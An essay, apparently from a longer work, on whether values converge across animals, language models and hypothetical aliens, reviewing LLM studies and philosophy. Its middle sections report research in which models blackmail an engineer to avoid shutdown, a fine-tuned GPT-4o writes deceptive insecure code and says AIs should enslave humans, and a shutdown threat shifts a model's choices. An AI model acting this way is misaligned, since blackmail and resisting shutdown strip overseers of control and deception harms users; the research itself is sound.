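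Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped within three rewrites, explaining that it would be "dishonest" to change its instructions without evidence of a problem. GPT-4o also wrote honesty into its prompts, but did not conclude that it should stop. The two models use the same word for a value, and perhaps mean much the same by it, but they differ on what it requires in this case. Grouping values into 21 categories makes such differences easy to miss, just as describing Darwin's bees as "serving the group" made them look more like people.

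The experiment provides little evidence that reflection makes values converge. Showing convergence would require models whose values differ at first and then become more alike, but these models agreed on honesty, clarity and curiosity from the start. They had already been through post-training, which gives a model its assistant behaviour and stated values, so they had stated values even when the prompt was empty. They also judged their own rewrites, with nobody to challenge them. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved when given them.

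### Whether models act on the values they state

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared five frontier models' stated preferences with their behavior. They first confirmed, using two methods, that each model had highly consistent preferences between entities. They then observed the models in other tasks without telling them to act on those preferences.

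| Behaviour | How it related to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising simulated users on donations | All five models gave advice that matched their preferences |
| Refusing requests | All five refused more often for entities they liked less |
| Answering a standard set of factual questions | Two models did slightly better for preferred entities, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference |
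| Complex tasks with many steps | No sign of a difference |

Stated preferences therefore predict some of what models do, but they predict advice much better than effort. Advice is the easier test because giving it is closer to answering a question about preferences. The lack of a difference in effort is also hard to interpret. A nurse may like some patients better than others and still treat them all equally well, because fairness matters more to the nurse. Similarly, a model that worked equally hard for everyone could have weak preferences, or a stronger preference for doing its job properly.

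Associations between words are an even less certain guide. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites findings that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but does not systematically favour men when it selects candidates for those jobs.

Economic games let researchers estimate values from choices about money. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) had models divide a sum with a partner who had no say. Most models favoured equal shares. Using the same formula for dislike of inequality that DeepMind's researchers built into artificial agents, the team estimated that the models' dislike was stronger than is usual in experiments on people. But the models took more for themselves when the social context was hidden, so their generosity seems to depend partly on recognising that the situation is about sharing.

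*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. In tasks designed to reveal preferences, models gave considerable weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment. They gave both less weight in strategic games, where the results also depended on other players' choices. Researchers have evidence that people's choices in the simpler tasks correspond to their behaviour in games, but they can't assume the same of models.

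These two studies reach different conclusions about whether models dislike inequality. In the 2026 study, models gave almost no weight to the gap between their own payoff and their partner's. The statistical methods may explain some of the difference. Cook and colleagues' formula has no separate term for generosity, so it treats an even split as dislike of inequality, while the newer analysis gives the partner's payoff its own weight. Researchers can therefore disagree about which value the models share even when the models divide money in the same way.

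In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals in a game. Players pick one of six potions and try to work out its recipe of two or four ingredients. They are not paid for learning recipes or told that a test will follow. The 175 people who had played the game spread their choices widely and gradually learned many of the recipes. The researchers ran each of five models 50 times.

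Most of the models behaved differently from people. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B often found one recipe that worked and kept making that potion. They succeeded more often than people while they could choose the goal, but did much worse when the surprise test required other potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the easier potions and performed poorly throughout, although it did better when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. Behavior differed clearly between models but varied little between runs of the same model.

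All six of Stroganov's models wrote curiosity into their instructions, and a curious player would have a reason to try the other recipes. The comparison is loose, because only Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both experiments, and its poor results may reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of curiosity. A better test would have each model write its own instructions and then play the game under them. Researchers could then see whether models that include curiosity in their instructions explore more than those that do not.

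## Why language models agree with one another

Language models from rival companies broadly agree about which outcomes are good, but this supports the convergence of values only if each model worked out the same values separately, by reasoning. They may instead have learned their values from the same human writing, or their makers may have wanted similar assistants. Some models also learn from text that other models produced. In any of these cases, the agreement would have a common cause, and dozens of models might provide little more evidence than one.

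The table shows what each explanation predicts. A base model is a language model before post-training, when it has only learned to predict text.

| Explanation | Where models should agree | What should weaken the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared human text | In base models too, and on clichés and mistakes as well as values | Training on different text |
| Similar aims | Mainly after post-training, and on whatever the companies asked for | Companies asking for different things |
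| Learning from other models | Most closely among models with the same teacher, down to odd details | Training on text that no model wrote |
| Independent reasoning | More as models reason better, even where their text and training point elsewhere | Poor reasoning, but not different text or aims |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A company may ask its model to be honest because human writing praises honesty, and a model may reach a conclusion by reasoning with arguments it learned from people.

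### Agreement before post-training

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated where models' repetitive answers come from. They asked models at successive stages of post-training 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. After the first stage, in which a model learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers, its 50 answers to a question often read like paraphrases of one another. Later stages made the answers only slightly more alike.

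To test whether the first stage created this sameness or only brought it out, the researchers trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The model then clearly favoured certain metaphors for topics that were not in those examples, such as a river for time. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich made no difference, and the model still chose a river in 48% of its answers. The preference changed only after five to seven copies of the sandwich example were included.

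Base models have such favourites even without this training. Llama's base model compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm when given only the start of a metaphor. But when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, three base models settled on a few favourites. The table gives each model's most common choice.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
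| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |

Three different organisations built these models, and all three models tend to compare doubt to a shadow. People often make that comparison in writing, and the models learned from what people wrote, so their agreement doesn't show that intelligent minds in general are drawn to it. The models' agreement that honesty is good could have the same origin.

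Metaphors aren't values, though, and the frequency of a comparison in the training text did not by itself predict whether a model would favour it. Post-training also sometimes changed which comparison a model favoured. Fortier and colleagues suspect that base models contain several competing tendencies, and that the prompt or later training brings out one of them. If values work the same way, post-training would select among the possible characters that shared text supplies.

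Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers, which is why a teacher who suspects copying looks at what two students got wrong. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found shared mistakes among language models in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 short moral scenarios from published psychology experiments and greatly changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. 374 Americans and four models rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The table shows average ratings for three of the scenarios.

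| What the person did | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to free *wrongfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to free *rightfully* convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to *shame* him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to *shave* him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closed a lift door on an elderly *neighbour* | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closed a lift door on an elderly *mosquito* | 1.22 | −3.28 |

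On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the reworded ones, those correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64, but the models' ratings still correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.92. The 0.92 figure means little because it comes from comparing Llama with Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments.

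The models' ratings of the new scenarios also correlated at 0.82 to 0.98 with people's ratings of the *old* ones. The models agreed largely because they were still rating the scenarios as if they were the familiar versions. A researcher who used only the original scenarios would have found almost perfect agreement among four models and several hundred people, and might have thought they all judged the same way.

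These four models are old, and current ones would probably detect the mosquito. Every prompt also included the same worked examples, which may have brought the models' ratings closer together. Schröder and colleagues stress that the models differed in which rewordings affected their ratings. Their experiment shows that familiar text can produce what looks like moral agreement, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the agreement among today's models has this cause.

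### What the companies ask for

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave and train them accordingly. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The table compares the two documents, using the definitions of OpenAI's values in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

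| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Claude should not deceive people, even with white lies | Models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and how certain they are |
| Care | Genuine concern for others, together with the practical wisdom to act on it | Attention to the people affected, respect for social and professional norms, and reliable work |
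| Human oversight | For now, not undermining it generally comes before other ethical considerations | Models should support oversight, correction and shutdown |

Anthropic and OpenAI have such similar aims for their models that we should expect Claude and GPT models to describe themselves in similar terms, whatever effect intelligence has on values. The companies' aims aren't independent either, because their staff live in the same region and read the same research, and both companies sell to many of the same customers, who don't want an assistant that lies to them.

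Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents differ more than a list of their headings suggests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom, and prefers judgement to strict rules. OpenAI describes care mostly as a way of working. Before the October update, its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's set of principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October changes widened the gap.

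If similar aims explain the agreement among models, models should differ where their developers' aims differ. Gundlach found that Anthropic's models stood out on questions about human authority, which loosely fits this prediction because authority is one of the subjects the two companies approach differently.

The October update also allows a more precise test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI devoted whole sections of the earlier Model Spec to asking models to love humanity and be curious, then cut most of this as style guidance. Curiosity was one of three values that all six of Stroganov's models wrote into their own instructions. If the models did so because their makers had asked for curiosity, OpenAI's later models should mention it less often, while other companies' models should mention it as often as before. The test would be imperfect because OpenAI might still reward curious answers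 without saying so in the Spec.

### How training changes conduct

A company can ask for honesty without getting it, so we also need to know how much training changes what a model does. Anthropic researchers had earlier tested models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas, and some of them behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude did this and how to stop it.

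They concluded that Claude's safety training had been almost entirely about conversations and did not cover situations in which a model acts on its own with software tools. In those situations, Claude fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in similar stories during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Much of that probably came from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

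The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training. The percentages are averages over three kinds of dilemma.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

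The advice worked best, even though it resembled the test least. In the advice, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. It also required far less text than the examples of resisting temptation. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

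These results support the view that models agree both because they were trained on shared text and because their developers have similar aims. Models from different companies misbehaved in the same story, as we would expect if they had all been trained on similar fiction. A modest amount of new text that reflected one company's aims also changed Claude's conduct a great deal.

Kutasov and colleagues found that explanations changed Claude more than examples did, but they used only reasons that supported the constitution. Someone who believes in independent reasoning might conclude that good reasons persuaded Claude. To test that, researchers would have to write equally careful reasons for opposite values and see whether they worked as well. If they did, Claude would have been learning a coherent character, whether or not the reasons were good.

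The experiments also show that tests resembling a model's training can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. So two models could both score perfectly on a familiar test of honesty and still act quite differently elsewhere.

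### Models that learn from other models

Claude wrote most of the text in these experiments. To produce the advice, it drafted the dilemmas, answered them, and rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewrite, misconduct stayed at 19%. A later Claude may therefore agree with an earlier one because it was trained on the earlier one's writing.

Models can also pick up values from other companies' models. Developers often use existing models to produce training text because human writing is scarce and expensive to label. They collect much of the rest from the web, where chatbot answers are now common. Early versions of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT. If a model can pick up another model's name from training text, it could easily pick up that model's opinions too.

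Fortier and colleagues cite research showing that models trained on other models' text inherit and amplify those models' lack of variety. They also cite an experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues in which a model passed on traits through seemingly unrelated data. A model with a fondness for owls produced lists of numbers, and another copy of its base model came to prefer owls after training on those lists. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it probably explains little of the agreement between different companies' models. Ordinary text that openly expresses a view would not have this limitation.

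Companies rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to estimate how much of the agreement comes from copying. Researchers could measure this by training two otherwise identical models, one on text from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and one on later text. If copying matters, the model trained on later text should agree more closely with today's assistants. The comparison would have to account for changes in what people wrote over the same period.

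### When narrow training turns values bad

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found it easy to make a capable model express bad values without making it less capable, which is evidence that capability alone doesn't give a model good values. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none to the same questions. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

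In a control experiment, the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant wrote the same flawed code, but training on these examples did not have the same effect on the model's other answers. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which was deceiving people in the original set and helping them in the control set.

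This result is good evidence that capability does not determine which values a model expresses. Training on six thousand coding examples can't have erased much of what GPT-4o had learned about ethics, yet its answers changed. The result also counts against Railton's proposed connection between intelligence and ethical sensitivity, at least for language models, since the training damaged ethical sensitivity without a comparable loss of intelligence.

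This is weaker evidence about what models would value after reflection. Nobody gave the model time to examine its new opinions, and only about 20% of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned. Those answers also sound like a film villain's. Human writing contains many characters who deceive people and want power, so a model that learns to deceive may take on the rest of the character too. Conversely, Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about admirable AIs improved conduct that the stories did not cover. In both cases, the model seems to have moved between characters it had already learned from human text.

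### The mining company and the aliens

The most direct attempt to find independent reasoning in a base model, one without post-training, is a small experiment that an independent researcher described on an online forum. The prompt put Qwen3 8B in charge of a mining company on another planet, where a native species, the Veth, forms lasting social bonds and shows distress when they are broken. In this scenario, capturing the Veth and using them as unpaid labour would cut costs by 40% and triple output, with no legal risk, and nobody outside the company would find out. The model had to reason from first principles, without appealing to moral rules, laws or consensus.

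The model gave 49 coherent answers in 50 trials, and 82% of them advised against the proposal and treated the interests of the Veth as a reason in themselves. The researcher excluded answers that objected only on business grounds from this figure. The design is strong because a company's post-training can't explain the result and the scenario rewards the opposite answer. The researcher was open about the small budget and drew no firm conclusion.

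But models trained on human writing could easily produce the same result without any independent reasoning. The prompt combines captivity, unpaid labour, a native people and separated companions, which also appear together in a large literature against slavery and colonial rule. Writers on animal welfare similarly argue from social bonds and distress. The setting is also familiar from the film *Avatar*, in which a mining company threatens the native people of an alien moon and the audience is meant to side with them. A model that predicts how such a text continues will usually predict an objection. Telling it to ignore moral consensus doesn't remove the influence of its training data, and many of the writers in that data also claim to argue from first principles.

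The questions also led the model towards its answer. Before giving a verdict, it had to describe what the Veth might be feeling, say how the proposal would affect their interests, and consider whether the company had any reason to override them. A better test would give these questions to some copies of the model and questions about costs and output to other copies.

Using a base model doesn't rule out the influence of chatbots either. Alibaba says it used earlier Qwen models to write a large amount of Qwen3's pretraining text, including instructions and answers to questions. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3's base model settled on its most common metaphors with less prompting than the others, and suggest that it may have been trained on more assistant-style text. The model that rejected slavery may therefore have been trained partly on text from assistants that would also have rejected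 it.

In another 26 coherent trials, the prompt added that the company would shut the model down unless it chose the most profitable policy. The share of answers against the proposal fell to 65%. One might expect the threat to have less effect on a mind that valued the welfare of the Veth for its own sake, but with so few trials the drop could be due to chance.

The same researcher had earlier given a similar scenario to five post-trained models. One refused to answer in all 20 trials. For the other four, the share of answers objecting on behalf of the Veth was 50% for Llama 3.1 8B, 55% for Llama 3.3 70B, 70% for Llama 4 Scout and 80% for Qwen3 32B, which the researcher took as a sign that better reasoning brings convergence. However, these models also differ in their training text and post-training, and each percentage comes from only 20 trials. The later result fits this explanation poorly,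 because the small Qwen3 base model scored as high as the much larger Qwen3 and well above a Llama of its own size. The prompts differed slightly, but the comparison suggests that a model's family matters more than its ability.

### Representing values alike

A more ambitious argument for convergence starts from how models represent the world. A model converts each input into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as the position of a point in space. Inputs that the model treats as similar lie close together. To compare two models, researchers can check whether each input has the same neighbours in both. If "theft" lies near "fraud" and "burglary" in both models, they represent it alike, even if the numbers are quite different.

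In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, even when the models have different designs and learn from different data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, and suggested that it happens because the models are all learning about the same world. Someone might hope that sufficiently good models will all find the same values too.

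*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two results from the same year that limit the hypothesis. Usama and Chang compared models' internal representations with a measure on which 1 means a perfect match. Similarity was 0.875 just before the models committed to an answer and 0.274 just afterwards. It was also higher on problems that all the models failed (0.897) than on problems that they solved (0.830). In the other result, models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, matched much less well when researchers had to find the right match among millions of candidates. Neither result undermines the finding that models trained on the same kind of data become more alike as they grow.

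These results concern knowledge and problem-solving, so they bear only indirectly on values. But they show that models can represent a problem in nearly the same way and then process it differently once they have to answer.

Even identical representations would not show that models share values because, as Dung argues, understanding morality does not entail being motivated by it. Two models could represent the values of abolitionists and slave owners identically and still side with opposite groups.

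Language models can identify interests or values without fully adopting them. In one of the earlier trials about the Veth, Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified their interests and then described how the company could exploit them. Kutasov and colleagues found that after training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. They had learned which values Claude was supposed to have without fully adopting them.

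### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One approach is to remove moral content from the training text. If a model that had never read a moral argument still objected to exploiting the Veth, shared text would be a much less likely explanation. But words such as "steal", "cruel" and "betray" carry moral judgement, as does nearly every story. A model trained without any of this could hardly discuss people, so its failure to object would prove little. Researchers could instead remove everything on one subject, such as slavery and forced labour, and compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the full text. Even then, the model might reach the same conclusion by analogy with kidnapping or theft, and drawing such analogies is arguably what reasoning is.

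Training models on historical text avoids some of these problems. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have been training models only on text from before a chosen year, such as 1913. An earlier cutoff would be more useful for studying values. If models get their values from their training text, a model trained on writing from a society that accepted slavery should accept it too. If the model came to reject slavery after long reasoning, and did so much more often than the writers in its training text, that would be evidence of independent reasoning. Researchers would have to test several questions, including some on which modern opinion may be wrong. They would also need to avoid using a modern model to turn the historical one into an assistant. The period's dissenters would remain a problem, because their arguments would also be in the training text.

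Training a model on non-human data, such as recordings of whales or the movements of ants, would give the greatest independence, but nobody could then ask the model about right and wrong. Researchers would have to infer its values from its behaviour, which is also difficult with animals and artificial agents. They would also have to give it a task, and the choice of task might determine its values.

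The most practical experiment would train copies of one model towards opposed values. One copy might learn from arguments that loyalty to friends matters more than fairness to strangers, and another from equally well-written arguments for the reverse. Each copy would then reflect alone, with no reward for agreeing, so that conformity could not make their values converge. The researchers would measure how far apart the copies' choices were before and after reflection, both in tasks and in answers to questions.

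If the copies kept the values they were trained to have, that would be evidence against independent reasoning, at least at their level of ability. If their values converged, the cause might still be the human text they had in common, since Claude fell back on its pretraining when later training did not cover a situation. Researchers could check by repeating the experiment with base models trained on different text, ideally from different periods. If the copies returned to the values their own base model favoured, they would be reverting to their pretraining text. If copies of every base model arrived at the same values, including some that none of the base models favoured at first, that would be the strongest evidence for convergence that language models could provide.

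Researchers have already completed the first half of this design. Betley and colleagues accidentally gave a model bad values while training it to write insecure code. According to a reader's comment in the Hacker News discussion of *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic used a method called Model Spec Midtraining to train Llama and Qwen models towards various toy values, and these affected the models' answers to loosely related questions. For the second half, researchers could adapt Stroganov's procedure and let each of these models rewrite its instructions, starting from its distinct values.

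## From the minds observed to minds in general

Suppose further experiments showed that crows, people and language models share several values that none of them got from the others. Someone who expects all minds to converge would still have to show that minds from elsewhere would share those values, and that long reflection would not undo the agreement. Anyone who took the agreement as a sign that the values are correct would need a further argument.

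### One planet

All the animals researchers have tested share a common ancestor, and people built all the machines. Something peculiar to Earth may therefore lead all of these minds toward similar values. Testing more species from Earth can't show how strong this influence is, because measuring it would require minds from at least two planets.

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum thinks we can use biology to learn something about minds we haven't observed. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), he argues that complex life must come from natural selection wherever it exists, because complexity can build up only if useful changes survive and harmful ones disappear. Where a problem has few solutions, selection should produce the same ones repeatedly. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and all of them use wings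 because there is hardly any other way to fly.

Kershenbaum expects social life to recur too, since two organisms on any planet will cooperate if both benefit. A species that built radio telescopes would need something like language to organise the work. It would probably also have stories and songs, because these helped our ancestors live in groups long before science existed.

Wings are a poor analogy for values. Physics allows few ways to fly, but under the folk theorem for repeated games, a huge range of social arrangements can be stable, including exploitation and pointless taboos. Even if cooperation were as widespread in the universe as wings are on Earth, we would still know little about who cooperates with whom or on what terms.

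Kershenbaum is less sure about relatedness. Garget, in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, reports his view that biologists' models of cooperation apply across the universe. But he told Quanta Magazine that much of the cooperation on Earth depends on kinship, and that aliens may be related to one another in completely different ways. Both statements can be true, because the same rule could produce very different values where relatedness differs. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours losing 1 unit of fitness to help a full sibling only if the sibling gains more than 2. If an alien's companions were exact copies of it, any gain above 1 would be enough, and selection would favour sacrifices that few people make even for their families. If aliens constantly mixed their genes with those of strangers, nobody would be closer kin than anybody else, and selection would not favour sacrifice on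 the basis of kinship at all.

This reasoning also applies only to minds that evolved. A designer could in principle build minds that selection would never produce, and nobody knows how to count possible minds or how to weight each kind. The convergent morality thesis is about a share of possible minds, so it is hard to test unless we restrict it to the minds that evolution or training are likely to produce.

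### Estimating what distant civilisations want

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes how someone might estimate the values of civilisations that we can never contact. He wanted the estimate for an argument about cooperation, which starts from a game by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who can't communicate each choose between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more players. Each player gets $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. A player who knows that all 20 think alike can expect the others to make the same choice, which seems to be a reason to give.

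Oesterheld argues that in a large enough universe, civilisations face a similar choice about whether to promote one another's values. Many philosophers would reject this, because a decision made here can't cause anything in a distant civilisation. The method for estimating values doesn't depend on who is right.

Evidence can come from what people value and from the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution. In principle we could work out from these processes what any civilisation wants, but doing so in detail is too hard. Oesterheld therefore suggests starting with human values as a list of candidates and asking whether evolution would generally favour each one or whether it is an accident of our history. He warns against making up stories afterwards about why a human custom had to arise. Researchers would also have to think of values that nobody on Earth holds,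 since a list of human values won't include them.

So far the method has produced few answers. Oesterheld is sure that aliens care less than people do about the Bible or the United States, and fairly confident that many of them care about satisfying the preferences of some others, such as those who can return a favour. The second claim is more interesting, but reciprocity is useful to minds with very different aims, so these aliens may care about others' preferences only as a means to their own ends.

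Darwin's distinction between form and content is a problem for more specific answers. Oesterheld cites research in which people supported policies, such as legalising marijuana or acting on climate change, mainly when they expected them to make future society more caring and moral. Aliens might feel the same way about distant societies. But he points out that a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would probably disagree about what counts as caring and moral, and an alien might disagree with both.

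Researchers now call the underlying idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. Judging by the titles in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, most of the later work is about when and how to cooperate, and little of it tries to find out what distant minds want.

### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that advanced civilisations may have norms that we ought to respect. The cosmic host is his name for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent machines, the creators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, or one of many.

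The members of the host might have come to want the same things. Bostrom suggests that societies able to redesign themselves and consult AI advisers could be drawn towards the same values wherever they began. Even AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended values might nearly all deviate from those values in the same direction. He adds that the lack of convergence on Earth so far is weak evidence against it, because technology will change our circumstances so much. That seems fair, but if we can learn little about advanced civilisations from present conditions, then the values humans already share are also weak evidence for convergence.

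Alternatively, the members might still want different things and have struck a deal, which would be compromise rather than convergence.

A critique posted on an online forum in 2026 breaks Bostrom's argument into five assumptions, each depending on the earlier ones. The civilisations must be rational in a sense we would recognise, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the universe at large. Those preferences must give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligent AI must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% probability given the earlier ones (an invented figure, and perhaps a generous one), the probability that all five hold would be about 33%.

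The critique raises doubts about most of the steps. Messages between stars take so long that civilisations could hardly negotiate a norm or enforce it. Some may avoid contact or not care what happens elsewhere. If one civilisation can impose a rule on the rest at almost no cost, the result is domination, not a shared norm. The critique also cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence. On his account, dolphins and octopuses lack radio telescopes because they don't need them. If he is right, the storytelling telescope builders that Kershenbaum describes may be rare even among intelligent species.

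The critique then gives its own list of norms that reflective civilisations might share: accurate beliefs, impartiality, preventing extreme suffering, cooperating at a distance and avoiding irreversible steps. Each is plausible, but many people who write about the far future already accept them, which is a reason to be suspicious of the list.

### Agreement that may run out

Even among humans, the values people share now may not be the ones they would share after reflection. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that agreement on instrumental values such as health and wealth will break down as those things become plentiful. Suppose one person thinks only pleasure makes a life good, and another thinks only getting what one wants does. Both favour curing diseases. But a society that could shape minds as it liked might offer the first person a life of uniform bliss with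 hardly any desires, which could be close to worthless by the second person's standard.

Two groups might also agree on the first hundred improvements to the world and then disagree about the next. The 2026 critique reports early results from language models that look a little like this. The models read 30 moral scenarios, many of which set human welfare against something larger. GPT-5.1 generally prioritised reducing suffering, while Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to influence, and sided with the cosmic host more often when its instructions treated the host as 90% likely to exist. Still, models from these companies agree about many easier choices.

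Conformity can make agreement look deeper than it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which came under intense pressure from the US government to end polygamy. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A survey today would show that they agree with other Americans, but not how that agreement came about.

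Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that the world's values seem to have been converging on liberal democratic ones, and cite the World Values Survey. They may be granting too much, since Jackson and Medvedev found in the same survey that countries had moved apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill still doubt the trend would continue. It may have been a single wave of change, and a different one could easily have happened instead. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform. None of these causes would necessarily operate in a world where AI does most of the work.

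Their last argument is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Future people may also alter their own minds and rely on AI advisers with different training, which would let their moral views develop in many more directions.

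### Whether reflection removes differences

The opposing argument is that people disagree largely because they make mistakes, either about the facts or in reasoning from principles they share. Bostrom once compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. AI advisers that reasoned much better could correct such mistakes, and if these caused most disagreement, reflection would bring people closer to agreement.

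Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to remove many of these errors but doubt this would be enough. People who made no mistakes could still differ over how much weight to give an intuition against a simple principle, how to trade one good against another, or how far to move from their present values. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these choices free parameters. Even two people who became utilitarians, and so wanted only to maximise wellbeing, might disagree about which experiences are best, including some that nobody has had.

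This is a good argument against very close agreement, which interests Moorhouse and MacAskill because they think a small difference in values could make one person's ideal future nearly worthless to another. The convergent morality thesis requires only that values roughly coincide. The two utilitarians would both still oppose torture, so the thesis could be true even if the free parameters never settled.

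Computer simulations also suggest that reflection could bring people closer to agreement without producing full agreement. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, modelled reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The method increased agreement among the simulated reasoners, but they did not all reach the same result. In another model, each reasoner reached an equilibrium, but the group had trouble converging on a small number of equilibria. These simulations show what the search for consistency can do under their designers' assumptions, but not how much people's starting points differ or which arguments would persuade them.

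Accidents may also affect which views people reach. Oesterheld cites an experiment in which the order of thought experiments affected even philosophers' judgements. A person who settles on a view early and then resists further arguments could have reached a different view had they heard the arguments in a different order. He also warns that it is easy to define reflection so that it leads to one's own opinions. His example is a mother who reasons that everyone would put her son first if they spent as much time with him as she has.

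People also might not act on the conclusions they would reach after reflection. Someone choosing a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after ages of impartial thought, they would spend the money on strangers, but still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people would treat the advice of a far more reflective self in much the same way. Values could still converge after reflection, but that convergence might never affect anything.

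### What could tell drift from convergence

A simple model shows which observations would help. Place each mind's values on a line, and let each step of reflection move them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. In one version, nothing else happens. In the other, each step also takes both minds a tenth of the way towards the same destination. If D is the average squared distance between the two minds, each step changes it as follows:

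- with no shared pull, D becomes D + 2;
- with a shared pull, D becomes 0.81D + 2.

The 2 is the sum of both minds' random variation, and 0.81 is 0.9 squared. The table gives the square root of D, which is roughly the typical distance.

| Distance at the start | Steps of reflection | No shared pull | Shared pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 100 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 20.5 | 7.6 |
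| 20 | 100 | 24.5 | 3.2 |

The people who walk 100 miles end up far apart only if nothing draws them to the same place, and a fairly weak pull would be enough to keep them together. The two sides disagree about whether there is such a pull, so the analogy illustrates the argument for drift but adds little support to it.

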